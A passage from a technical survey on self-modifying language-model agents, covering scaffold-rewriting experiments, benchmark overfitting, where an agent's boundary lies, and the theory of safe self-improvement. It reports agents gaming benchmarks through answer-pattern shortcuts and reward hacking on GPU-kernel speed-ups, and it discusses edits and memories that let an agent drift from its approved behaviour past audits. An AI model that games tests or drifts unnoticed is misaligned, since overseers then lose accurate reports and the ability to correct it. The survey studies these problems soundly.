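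On this reading, agents that edit themselves give the outer loop more candidates to choose from, but not better ones. This advantage is limited because a 43% success rate can grow by a factor of at most 2.3. The experiment without an archive also fits this reading, because it removed selection and the score barely changed.

The logs also include edits that began with a goal written by the developers, such as avoiding empty patches. Every surviving agent with that goal produced fewer empty patches. But edits with developer-written goals changed the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for edits based on o1's diagnosis of a failure. An edit can apparently achieve its goal with little effect on the score.

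He's analysis covers one system with one pair of models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The DGM tested each agent only once, and it tested most of the Polyglot agents on just ten tasks. A correct diagnosis may also fail to lead to a repair if the task has a second obstacle that the edit doesn't remove.

### When feedback does help

In He's controlled studies, the editor saw the failed question and its correct answer, and this feedback helped it fix that question, an effect missing from the DGM's logs. When Qwen3-4B revised a prompt with no planted errors, it fixed the question shown in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. When it revised the prompt containing three bad rules, it fixed the question shown 61% of the time and other failures 24% of the time.

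Repairing the question shown is not enough to raise the score, because an edit also breaks answers that used to be correct:

change in score = (failures repaired − correct answers broken) / number of questions

Revisions of the clean prompt fixed about 10 wrong answers and broke about 44 correct ones out of 180 questions, which produced the 19-point loss mentioned earlier. Revisions of the faulty prompt fixed about 21 and broke about 11. The loss on the clean prompt shrank to 9.8 points when answers could be longer and the grader was more lenient. In a second study, He prevented the editor from changing the instructions about answer format, and revisions of the clean prompt then lowered the score on held-out questions by at most 1 point.

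The editor's explanations were often wrong. One bad rule told the agent to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the grader expected "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, the editor said the agent hadn't followed the rule, when it had. None of the editor's 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

He also tested an agent that answers questions about a shop's database by writing short programs. The programs call a library of helper functions in which He had planted bugs, such as reading only the first page of a customer's orders. Seeing a similar failure helped as much as seeing the failure itself, because the same bug caused both. A failure from a different family of questions helped much less. Held-out accuracy rose by 11.2 points when the editor was restricted to the faulty part, but by only 4.4 when it was unrestricted. More than half of the unrestricted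 rewrites left the agent unchanged.

The search method mattered less than whether the prompt had a fault to remove. Eight rounds of edits to a single part of the prompt gained about as much from removing the planted rounding rule as the earlier eight rounds of whole rewrites, and so did GEPA with a similar budget. On average, neither single-part edits nor GEPA improved a prompt without the planted rule.

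These results suggest that feedback helps when many failures share one cause that the editor can change. That would fit the finding that wrong answers hardly harm prompt optimization, if most prompts contain no such fault. It might also explain the DGM's logs, where only about 17% of an agent's failures on SWE-bench had a visible scaffold problem, such as an empty patch. This explanation is tentative because the studies used small models and did not isolate the effect of a shared cause from other differences between the prompts.

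### Fitting the scaffold to the search tasks

Selection can also favour edits that help only on the tasks used in the search. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, designed a method to prevent this and measured how well its gains carry over to other benchmarks. RRSI stands for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement. In machine learning, regularization means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. RRSI lets the editor change any part of the scaffold but restricts the search in five ways:

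- The number of separate changes allowed in one edit shrinks over the run, which makes it easier to see which change helped.
- A language model reads each edit before testing and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other content specific to the benchmark.
- A new scaffold may score below the best one so far only by a small margin, which reflects how much the original scaffold's score varies when tested repeatedly.
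- A scaffold that improves the score may use more tokens only in proportion to the improvement. The rule is ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS, where ΔC is the relative increase in tokens, ΔS is the gain in score, and β₀ and β₁ are constants.
- Parts of the scaffold that stop producing gains become candidates for deletion.

The table compares scaffolds evolved on a set of legal tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both the agent's model and the editor.

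| Scaffold | Legal tasks in the search | New legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per task (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Evolved without restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unrestricted search gained the most on the search tasks, but on the other benchmarks it added only 0.6 points while using 2.4 times as many tokens as the original. RRSI gained less on the search tasks but more on all the other benchmarks.

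RRSI still made only modest gains on tasks outside the search. Its largest gain on tasks used in the search was 14.1 points, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the same scaffold added only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The largest gain on any benchmark outside the search was 4.7 points, on JobBench, a set of office tasks. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from extra computation, since even their scaffold uses 55% more tokens than the original.

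Other studies have found similar gaps. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models revised their scaffolds based on five games from ARC-AGI-3. After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.42 points on those games and by 2.80 on twenty others. The scores from ten tests of one unchanged scaffold on the twenty games had a standard deviation of 3.99 points, so a single run could not reveal a 2.80-point gain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), a search on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 brought no significant gain on 34 held-out tasks.

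### Shortcuts that held-out tasks miss

Even a gain on held-out tasks can be misleading if those tasks contain the same shortcut as the search tasks. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found a case in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. Whenever this option appears, it is the right answer. Three systems for rewriting scaffolds discovered this pattern. With the smallest model, one of the resulting agents correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71.

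Ding and colleagues split each gain into three parts using two additional agents. One is the original agent with as much computation as the new one. The other is the new agent with all detected shortcuts disabled. If S is the score on the search tasks, then

- extra computation = S(original with more computation) − S(original)
- overfitting = S(new) − S(new without shortcuts)
- remainder = S(new without shortcuts) − S(original with more computation)

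The three parts add up to the total gain. The analysis may miss some shortcuts, so the overfitting figure is a minimum, and the remainder is an upper limit on general improvement. An AI agent does the analysis, and a person checks its choices.

Of 25 combinations of system, model and benchmark, 21 produced a significant gain on the search tasks. On average, 54% of the gain came from overfitting and 14% from extra computation. A breakdown of the 21 results shows that these averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

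| Benchmark | Number of gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied ideas) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

In the most extreme case, on ALFWorld, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the scaffold of an agent that ran on a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The resulting 503-line program solved every search task without calling the small model. It contained lists of where objects are usually found and fixed recipes for each type of task.

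On SWE-bench, most of the gains did not come from shortcuts or extra computation, which is a good sign for the coding agents described earlier. But in two of the five cases, the new scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The gains in those two cases probably came from luck, or from overfitting to the search tasks too subtly for the analysis to detect.

In three of the 25 combinations, Opus 4.8 edited the scaffold of an agent that also ran on Opus 4.8, which is close to self-modification. On LiveMath, the entire gain of 48.6 points came from the shortcut. On CREATE, three quarters of the gain came from extra computation, and on SWE-bench there was no gain.

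A fairer test of self-improvement would also have to directly measure how well a model builds scaffolds. *HarnessDev* (Yuhao Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a model first has to create a working scaffold and then improve it. The benchmark evaluates the scaffold instead of the model's own answers.

### Extra computation

CREATE gives higher scores to agents that produce more good and varied answers, so the evolved scaffolds simply called the model more often. Given the same computation, the original agent achieved half of the gain with Claude Haiku 4.5 and outperformed the evolved scaffold with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to Ding and colleagues, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* likewise found that rewriting the scaffold does not reliably beat repeatedly attempting a task or revising an answer with the same total budget.

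No one has tested the DGM this way. Its best SWE-bench agent makes several attempts at each task, so the starting agent would probably close some of the gap if it could do the same.

Mature scaffolds differ little in how many tasks they solve. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in the coding agents Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Switching scaffolds changed about as many task results as running the same scaffold twice. Some models were exceptions, and OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one and 14 points ahead with another. Costs differed by as much as three to four times. Much of the large gain in self-editing experiments may therefore come from starting with a crude scaffold.

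### AIDE² and its hidden acceptance test

AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, has safeguards against overfitting and extra computation. It improves an agent that does AI research, such as training a model to reach a higher score. While the agent works on a task, it sees only a public score. The outer loop grades the agent's final solution on data the agent never sees, and accepts a rewrite only if its average grade on that data beats the best so far. Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers the model's tokens and the cost of running the code it writes, so a rewrite can't beat the best grade by spending more.

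AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

The outer loop selects on the private grades, so they are validation scores, and some of the rise may be luck. The stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the search. On all four, the best evolved agent matched or beat the human-designed one. One of them involved improving a weather-forecasting program, a kind of problem the search had not included.

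Some of the accepted changes use the budget better. The original agent always builds on its best solution so far and puts the full history into many of its prompts. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies and reads a short summary instead, which makes its prompts up to 50 times shorter and leaves money for more attempts. Another change fixed a problem with one task's scoring script, which crashed whenever a single test failed. The agent added code to prevent the crash, which helps it get a proper grade but doesn't make it better at research. This fix may account for a little of the measured gain.

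The search also reduced reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the purpose behind it. In a test of writing faster code for graphics chips, an agent counted as hacking if the speed-up it measured in isolation did not carry over to real training programs. The rate fell from 55% to 32% of 38 cases, although the grade did not measure hacking.

In the main AIDE² experiment, a fixed, human-designed research agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all 99 rewrites. In a separate comparison, an evolved agent took over as editor for three runs and reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed editor from the same starting point. The developers call this result inconclusive because there were so few runs. AIDE² therefore shows that a search can find general improvements to a scaffold, but it leaves open whether those improvements help the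 search itself.

### The ceiling of a frozen model

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that rewriting the scaffold can bring a frozen model closer to its ceiling but can't raise that ceiling. Let V be a measure of quality that can't exceed some limit B, and let η(t) be the gain in round t. If the agent starts at V₀, then

η(1) + η(2) + η(3) + … ≤ B − V₀.

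Suppose an agent starts at 0.4 and the limit is 0.9. Its gains can't total more than 0.5, so it can have at most 50 rounds that each add 0.01. If the search continues forever, the gains must shrink toward zero.

To apply this to self-modifying agents, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions:

- A new scaffold can give the agent access to better solutions while the model's weights W stay the same. For instance, an agent might write a script for testing its patches, which then lets it find fixes that it could not check before.
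- There is a highest quality V*(W) that the agent can't exceed with any scaffold the model is able to build.

The agent therefore levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the model can raise this limit. But the agent may improve a great deal before it levels off. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a safety audit should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the weights, since an agent's abilities can change even when its model is frozen.

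The mathematics is simple, and the second assumption already contains almost all of the conclusion. The paper acknowledges that neither assumption is a theorem. The argument does not establish how high the ceiling is, which is what matters in practice. A scaffold can contain programs that do things the model can't do alone. For example, the scaffold trained a text classifier on LawBench, and Gödel Agent solved the Game of 24 with a search algorithm. The ceiling therefore depends on which programs the model can write, not only on which questions it can answer. The ceiling also applies only if the model builds its own scaffold, whereas the program that solved ALFWorld without calling Qwen3.5-0.8B contained the knowledge of a much stronger editor.

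Neither of two datasets settles what produces the gains. When a coding agent repeatedly revised its work on 55 SWE-bench tasks, the gain from each round shrank toward zero. In 401 real programming sessions, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit to the next, but the same decline appears in programmers' work from before AI tools existed. An experiment proposed to settle the question, but not yet run, would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts.

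Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) did something close to the last part in *Elicitation or Expansion?*. They gave agents up to 128 attempts at each task, before and after an automatic search had improved the scaffold. If the new scaffold only makes the agent more reliable, its lead over the old one should shrink with more attempts. If it lets the agent solve new tasks, some of the lead should remain.

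On a version of LawBench, most of the gain was in reliability. With one attempt per task, the new scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 25 points, which put it 16 points ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the old scaffold. With 64 attempts, the gain was only 3 points, and the larger model was 4 points ahead. Of the 100 tasks, the smaller model solved 7 only with the new scaffold and 4 only with the old one.

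A scaffold can help more when it controls what information the agent finds. One HotpotQA question is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated its search for the question itself and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. Such cases support the first assumption. Across all the hard HotpotQA questions, though, the new scaffolds solved at most one more question in 128 attempts than the original, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved three more.

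SIA, Hebbar and colleagues' system, can change the model's weights as well as its scaffold. On LawBench, the editor rewrote the scaffold until accuracy stalled at 50.0%. It then used reinforcement learning to train a small set of additional weights for gpt-oss-120b, and accuracy rose to 70.1%. Changing both parts also beat changing the scaffold alone on the other two tasks. SIA produced a program for graphics chips that ran in 1,017 microseconds, compared with 1,161 for the previous best, and it improved a method for removing noise from genetic data.

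This is weak evidence that a frozen model has a ceiling, though it is what one would expect if there were one. A search can stall at 50% even if a better scaffold exists, and the training gave SIA many more attempts. Like the scaffold changes, the training used the LawBench test cases, so 70.1% is not a held-out score. The trial solutions in training were themselves classification programs, so the new weights raised accuracy by helping the model write better code. This makes it hard to separate what the model learned from what its programs do.

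## Where the agent ends once it can edit itself

Gödel Agent solved every puzzle in the Game of 24 after it replaced its language model with a search algorithm. This result shows that the agent became very good at the game only if the algorithm counts as part of the agent. If the algorithm is instead a tool in the agent's surroundings, the agent found a program that plays better than it does.

### One file through a run

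Suppose a coding agent can write to the folder that holds its own code. One file there, `edit.py`, is the tool it uses to view and change files. At first the tool can only show or overwrite whole files, like the DGM's original editing tool.

Python loads `edit.py` into memory when the agent starts. After that, the tool exists twice. The code in memory runs whenever the agent edits something, while the file on disk has no effect until Python loads it again. The run then has three steps:

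1. The agent opens `edit.py` with the tool that is already in memory. The file's text enters the prompt as an observation, just as the text of `products.py` would.
2. The agent writes a new version of the file that can show a range of lines and replace a single passage, as the DGM's agents learned to do. The agent is still using the old code.
3. The agent restarts itself, and Python loads the new version. A request to view a 2,000-line file can now return 40 lines, and an edit can leave the rest of the file untouched.

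Only the file's role changes between the end of step 2 and step 3. Its contents and folder stay the same. The new version was text that the agent could read, but it now helps build the prompts and carry out the actions, so it belongs to the scaffold Σ.

### How five criteria classify the file

The table shows whether the file on disk counts as part of the agent at each step.

| The agent is ... | Read | Rewritten | Loaded |
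| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| everything it can modify | yes | yes | yes |
| the model alone | no | no | no |
| the model and the scaffold now in use | no | no | yes |
| the whole lineage of versions | yes | yes | yes |
| whatever would adapt if its actions had different effects | only together with its developers | only together with the agent that rewrote it | only together with the agent that rewrote it |

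*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the criterion in the first row, defining the environment as an external module that the agent cannot modify. A compiler, Wikipedia and a second model that judges the answers therefore belong to the environment, while prompts and working memory belong to the agent. This criterion makes `edit.py` part of the agent from the start, but it also seems to include `products.py` and every other file the agent has permission to change.

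If only the model counts as the agent, this problem goes away and the boundary never moves. But then no agent with a frozen model can modify itself, and all agents that run on the same model are the same agent. That is hard to accept in cases like Ada's, described in *Measuring What Persists* (2026). Ada runs on Claude Sonnet, but everything that distinguishes it from other agents is kept outside the model, in stored memories and a document that sets out its voice, way of reasoning and eleven values. The design is meant to work with any model. *Hyperagents* goes further and defines an agent as any computable program, whether or not it calls a language model.

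Zhu and Cai include both the model and the scaffold in the agent. This matches the change in the role of `edit.py` at step 3. But step 3 also changes the scaffold, so strictly speaking the agent has replaced itself with another agent, and again no agent ever modifies itself.

If the whole lineage is treated as the agent, it remains the same agent through its edits, at least while each version has one successor. In the DGM's archive, however, a version can have several successors. Two agents on different branches run separately and may share little of their later code, so counting them as one agent would mean that the same agent can both pass and fail the same test.

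### Agents as systems that adapt

The criterion in the last row comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. In one of its examples, a mouse on ice can go left or right. A quarter of the time, it slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that goes right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, and the mouse learned this, it would go left.

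A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most policies learned by reinforcement learning the same way, counting the policy and its training process together as an agent, but usually not the frozen policy alone.

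Like the thermostat, the original `edit.py` reflects what the developers expected, so it is part of an adaptive system only if that system includes them. The new version reflects the experience of the agent that wrote it, which would have had less reason to add line ranges if all its files had been short. On this criterion, the important event is rewriting the file, not loading it.

A language model complicates the test because it can respond to new information in its prompt while its weights stay frozen. If a tool starts returning errors, the model may try another. In the mouse example, however, adaptation means learning from earlier trials. Ark retains nothing between runs, so it could repeat the same mistake each time, while an agent with saved notes might avoid it.

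If selection produced most of the DGM's gains, which is consistent with He's analysis, then by this criterion the part of the DGM that adapts to consequences is mainly the outer loop, which no agent in the archive can edit.

This criterion also doesn't always give a single answer, because Kenton and colleagues show that the result depends on which variables one includes. A common design in reinforcement learning has an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, and a coarser model contains one. The editor and the task agent in a hyperagent might also count as either two agents or one, depending on the model.

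### Repairing the controllability test

Ke and colleagues took their criterion from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which uses a stricter version. It treats Wikipedia as external because other users may change it unexpectedly, but treats an offline copy that only the agent may write to as internal memory.

Requiring exclusive control removes only some of the unwanted files. Ark works on a temporary copy of the shop's code that nobody else writes to, so `products.py` would still count as part of its memory. The rule also excludes too much. Users edit AGENTS.md as well, so it would fall outside the agent even though the scaffold loads it into every prompt. The model's weights would too, since the agent can't write to them. Ke and colleagues avoid this result only by limiting their definition to "external" modules, which assumes the boundary the definition is supposed to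 draw.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* considers coupling as well as controllability. Parts that people designed for each other, and that depend on each other, belong to one agent. This puts `products.py` outside the agent, because it works without Ark. Coupling is less helpful for instruction files. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), the coding agent Cline reads its own rule files, AGENTS.md, and the rule files of two other programming tools. Nobody wrote the other tools' files for Cline, but they still steer it.

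A better repair is to ask what the scaffold does with a file. The file is part of the agent if the scaffold routinely loads it into the prompt, or uses it to build prompts or carry out actions. Whether the agent can write to the file is then a separate question, and there are four combinations:

- used by the scaffold and writable, such as AGENTS.md when the agent works directly on the project;
- used by the scaffold but not writable, such as Prime Agent's base prompt;
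- writable but not used by the scaffold, such as `products.py`;
- neither, such as the hidden tests of a benchmark.

Only changes to files in the first group are self-modification. The repaired test gives the same boundary as the model-plus-scaffold criterion, and we can use controllability to identify which parts inside that boundary the agent can change.

Some files remain borderline because they have an intermediate role. Claude Code automatically loads only the beginning of its own notes, so a line further down has no effect unless the agent opens the file. A script that Live-SWE-agent writes for one task works like a built-in tool, but the agent runs it through the shell like any other program.

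Researchers may also have a good reason to draw the line elsewhere. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tests the same agents in several environments, so everything that stays the same across environments counts as the agent, including the small client program that sends its actions. Instructions and helper programs that an environment supplies count as part of the environment's description, even though they are in the agent's workspace. This rule is sensible for a fair comparison, and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* explicitly allows any framing that is consistent and useful. But the rule only identifies the agent at the start of a run, because the agent may then build new tools for itself.

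### What agents can write in practice

The table compares the main systems. The first five let an agent change itself while it runs, and the other four produce a new version.

| System | What the running agent can write | When the change takes effect | What the design keeps out of its reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes Agent | notes and skills | notes in the next session, skills once the folder is in place | weights, files that the user has protected |
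| Live-SWE-agent | tools for the current task | as soon as the tool exists | weights, main loop, hidden tests |
| Continual Harness | prompt, sub-agents, skills, memory | at the next step | weights, main loop, editing tools |
| Gödel Agent | any of its functions | at the next recursive call | weights of the models it calls |
| Self-programmed execution | the whole control program | immediately | weights, the software that runs the program, tools the user has not provided |
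| STOP | the code of the next improver | in the next round | weights, utility function, limits on model calls |
| SICA | the code of the next version | when the outer loop runs that version | weights, benchmarks, outer loop |
| DGM | a copy of its own code | in the child agent | weights, diagnosis step, evaluator, outer loop |
| DGM-H | a copy of its task agent and editor | in the child agent | weights, evaluator, number of rounds, choice of parents (in the main experiments), sandbox |

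People who call the last four cases self-modification treat the child as a later version of its parent, so they rely on the lineage criterion, at least along one line of descent. When applied to Gödel Agent, "self-modification" describes a change to a program that is still running.

The last column gives the developers' intentions, which generated programs don't always conform to, as STOP showed. An agent can also change models even if the weights are frozen, since the unrestricted Gödel Agent could switch to a stronger one.

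A sandbox limits access, and its limits need not coincide with the agent boundary. It can also restrict one side more than the other. In Rodionov's experiments, the agent and the environment run in separate software containers. The environment's server can read the agent's workspace, but the agent cannot directly access the code or data behind the task.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, do not look for one correct boundary. They provide a mathematical way to describe a situation with different boundaries and to work out how the descriptions are related. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple

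C = (A, E, ·).

A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's possible states, and a · e is the world that results from option a in state e. One can write a frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state.

Suppose three things determine how a repair turns out: whether `edit.py` replaces whole files or single passages, which of two patches the agent writes, and whether the project contains a second copy of the bug. Each has two possibilities, so there are eight possible worlds.

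The table has four rows and two columns if the agent chooses both the tool and the patch, but two rows and four columns if a developer chooses the tool. Both tables contain the same eight worlds, but in the second the choice of tool has moved from the agent to the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *externalizing*, and they call the reverse *internalizing*. An agent internalizes a choice when it gets permission to write to `edit.py`.

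An agent can also lose a choice by *committing*, which means giving up some of its options. If it installs the version that replaces single passages and then makes the file read-only, the table has two rows and two columns, and four of the eight worlds are no longer possible. After externalizing, the tool could still be of either kind. An agent that "can't edit its tool" may have either committed or externalized, but someone else controls what the tool will do only if the agent externalized.

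An agent that makes a commitment has fewer options afterward, which makes it a subagent of the earlier agent in a sense that Garrabrant and colleagues define precisely. They use the same idea for a member of a team, who controls only part of what the team does.

*Boundaries vs Frames* explains why this is more flexible than sorting objects into an inside and an outside. A frame instead divides up the possible states of the world. When a user and an agent both write in AGENTS.md, the user's possible contributions go into E, the agent's go into A, and the finished file is part of the resulting world. The file doesn't have to be assigned to either of them.

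*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves that an agent can't observe anything it controls. This seems to conflict with the run described earlier, in which the agent read `edit.py` and then rewrote it. In this theory, an agent controls a fact if one of its options makes the fact true in every environment and another makes it false in every environment. It observes a fact if, for any two options a and b, it also has the option "do a if the fact is true and b if it is false".

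Suppose an agent could both observe and control whether the run ends with the new tool installed. It could then adopt the policy "if the new tool will be installed at the end, keep the old one, and otherwise install the new one". Following this policy would lead to a contradiction, so no such agent exists. The conflict disappears when what the agent observes and what it controls are facts about different times. The agent can observe what the file contains at the start of the run and control what it contains at the end.

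Frames therefore help us state exactly what changes when an agent gains or loses control of a file, but they give us no way to decide which frame to use. They also assume the agent is free to choose, and describe only what it could do. The 2021 paper leaves probabilities for future work, so its frames can't show how likely a frozen model is to pick each option.

### Identity from one scaffold state to the next

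A boundary at one moment still doesn't determine which later versions are the same agent. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, approach this question through the states of the scaffold. They write a state as

s = (C, M, π, D),

where C is the text in the context window, M is the stored memory, π is a set of on/off policy settings, and D is the set of documents retrieved for the current call. Here π does not mean the agent's policy, as it did before. Each model call, memory write, retrieval or tool call can lead to a new state.

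The next step is to list what identifies the agent, such as its name, role and rules, and to turn each item into a condition on s. An item is active if it can affect the model's next output, so a rule that sits in memory without being retrieved is stored but not active. One clause of the formal definition conflicts with this, because it requires only that a memory item be in the store.

Perrier and Bennett then distinguish between items that each appear at some point and items that are all active at once. Ark's prompt contains only the last four steps. Suppose Ark reads a rule against changing tests at step 2 and a rule against deleting files at step 7. The first rule is in the prompt for steps 3 to 6 and the second for steps 8 to 11. Ark could state either rule correctly at the right moment, but at no step do both rules guide its action. In symbols, where ◇p means that p is true at some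 step in a period,

◇(p and q) implies ◇p and ◇q, but not the other way round.

This leads to two measures of how well an identity persists. The weak score is the share of time periods in which every item appears at some step, and the strong score is the share in which all of them are active at the same step. The strong score can never exceed the weak one. Ada's software adds the same identity statement to every call, apparently to address this problem.

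By this standard, an agent that replaces `edit.py` remains the same agent unless that tool is on the list. Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list, but after that one can measure whether the agent persists.

### The objection that no boundary moves

One can object that all this is only a matter of labels, because any self-modifying program is equivalent to a fixed program with more state. Let F stand for the Python interpreter and the frozen model, and let s contain every file and everything in memory. Then

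s(t+1) = F(s(t), input(t)).

When the agent rewrites `edit.py`, s changes, just as it does when the agent adds an entry to a list. F stays the same, so there is no self-modification and no boundary moves.

The mathematics is correct, and even theories of self-modifying agents take this form. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) represents all changes to an agent with one fixed function M. The functions p and h of an agentic machine are also fixed, even when the model writes the whole control program. O'Connor accepts that a person could have written any such program in advance, but says the difference is who or what is responsible for it.

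But programs can still differ under the new description, because it preserves which states an output can lead to. The model in Ark still can't change the system prompt during a run, and a model in self-programmed execution still can, whether we call the prompt part of the program or part of the state. The objection shows that the program allows us to draw the boundary in more than one place, but it doesn't show that the agent's power to change its own later behaviour is an illusion.

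The usual reply is that the choice of description matters in practice, for prediction, auditing and responsibility. The argument from prediction holds only when the complete state is unknown, since someone who knew it could make the same predictions with either description. In practice nobody knows it, and knowing F alone helps little, because F is the same for every agent that runs on the same model and interpreter. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing which parts of s work as instructions and which of those parts can change.

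An experiment by Rodionov suggests that an agent's performance can depend on whether the model or the control code applies a rule. A general agent scored lower on the ARC-AGI-3 games than an agent with a scaffold made for them. The general agent's instructions already explained when to reset a game, but the model had to apply the rule itself. When control code applied the rule instead, the general agent made up roughly 34% to 60% of the difference. Some of this gain may come from changes in how much computation the agent used.

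A badly chosen boundary can also lead to wrong predictions about an agent's incentives. Kenton and colleagues discuss a plausible model of the actor and critic that does not treat the actor as an agent. This model implies that the system has no incentive to influence its environment or its reward, but in practice the system tries to influence both.

For auditing, the most direct evidence comes from a small experiment by Tallam. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and had a file describing it as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam changed the file to describe a concise, decisive agent, and let the agent save memories from conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. He then restored the original file but kept the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers to five difficult workplace problems, such as whether to deploy a security patch with incomplete information.

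The score for decisiveness was 2.0 with the original file and no memories, and 7.0 with the new file. With the original file restored, it fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

An auditor who checked only the description would have found that it matched the original, even though the agent still behaved more like the decisive version. The restored text was in use, so it also counts as active in Perrier and Bennett's sense. Text has to be active to steer an agent, but being active doesn't guarantee that it will.

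Tallam interprets the result as a ratchet, in which an edit to the description shapes the memories, which then preserve its effect. The experiment can't establish this, because it didn't test an agent that had the same conversations but kept its original description. The users' preference for speed might have made the agent more decisive even without the edit. The result also rests on only five tasks and one judge. The experiment does show that restoring one file doesn't necessarily restore the agent, which is what matters for an audit.

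Tallam also proposes a formula for how hard each part of an agent is to oversee:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05).

Here μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe it. With Tallam's example values, which are not measurements, the description scores 0.02 and memory scores 0.61. In this example, the description changes more often, but memory is harder to inspect and undo.

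The argument from responsibility is weaker. If an agent deletes a user's files because of a line in AGENTS.md, it matters whether the developer, the user or the agent itself wrote that line. Finding out requires a record of who made each change, and that record is enough wherever we draw the agent's boundary.

Where people draw the agent's boundary affects which changes they review and what they check for. A team that regards AGENTS.md as part of the project will check whether an edit suits the project, while a team that regards it as part of the agent will also ask whether the agent still behaves as its users agreed. Tallam is mainly concerned that many small updates, each reasonable, could add up to behaviour that nobody approved. To notice this, people have to compare the current agent with the one they approved, which requires deciding which files to compare.

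## How practice compares with the theory of self-modification

Tallam worried that small, reasonable edits could add up to an agent that nobody approved. Theorists had already studied a version of this problem with ideal agents, which can prove or calculate the consequences of changing themselves. Language-model agents do neither, but theorists have identified what an agent would need to rewrite itself safely, and one can check which of those requirements current systems meet.

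### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. In *Gödel Machines*, the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its entire initial code and its utility function, which gives a value to every outcome. Part of the code is a proof searcher, which works through possible proofs one after another. It looks for a rewrite of the machine's code that provably satisfies

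expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing the search.

When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine rewrites itself. Schmidhuber calls a proved rewrite globally optimal because the right-hand side includes all the better rewrites that the search might still find. A rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

Nobody can build a language-model agent this way. To prove that a new tool will help, the machine would have to derive from axioms how a model with billions of weights responds to the tool's output. Jenny Zhang and colleagues point out that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore makes a change and then tests it.

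Even if proof were feasible, a machine that accepted only proven improvements would miss infinitely many real ones, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows. A computer can list everything that a fixed proof system proves, but it can't list all real improvements. Showing that a new program beats the old one may require showing that the old one would run forever, and no amount of waiting can confirm that. Testing can accept some improvements that can't be proven, but it is sometimes wrong.

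### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a middle way between proof and simple testing. An agent may adopt a change only with a statistical certificate, which limits the probability that the change is not an improvement. Each attempt has four steps:

1. An editor proposes a change and may try it out on development tasks.
2. The program freezes the new version, the current version, the scoring rule and the statistical test.
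3. It sets aside part of an error budget and then runs both versions on newly drawn tasks.
4. It installs the new version if the evidence passes the threshold and otherwise keeps the current one. In both cases, that part of the budget is gone.

The budget δ is the highest acceptable probability that the agent ever adopts a change that doesn't help. Attempt number k can use

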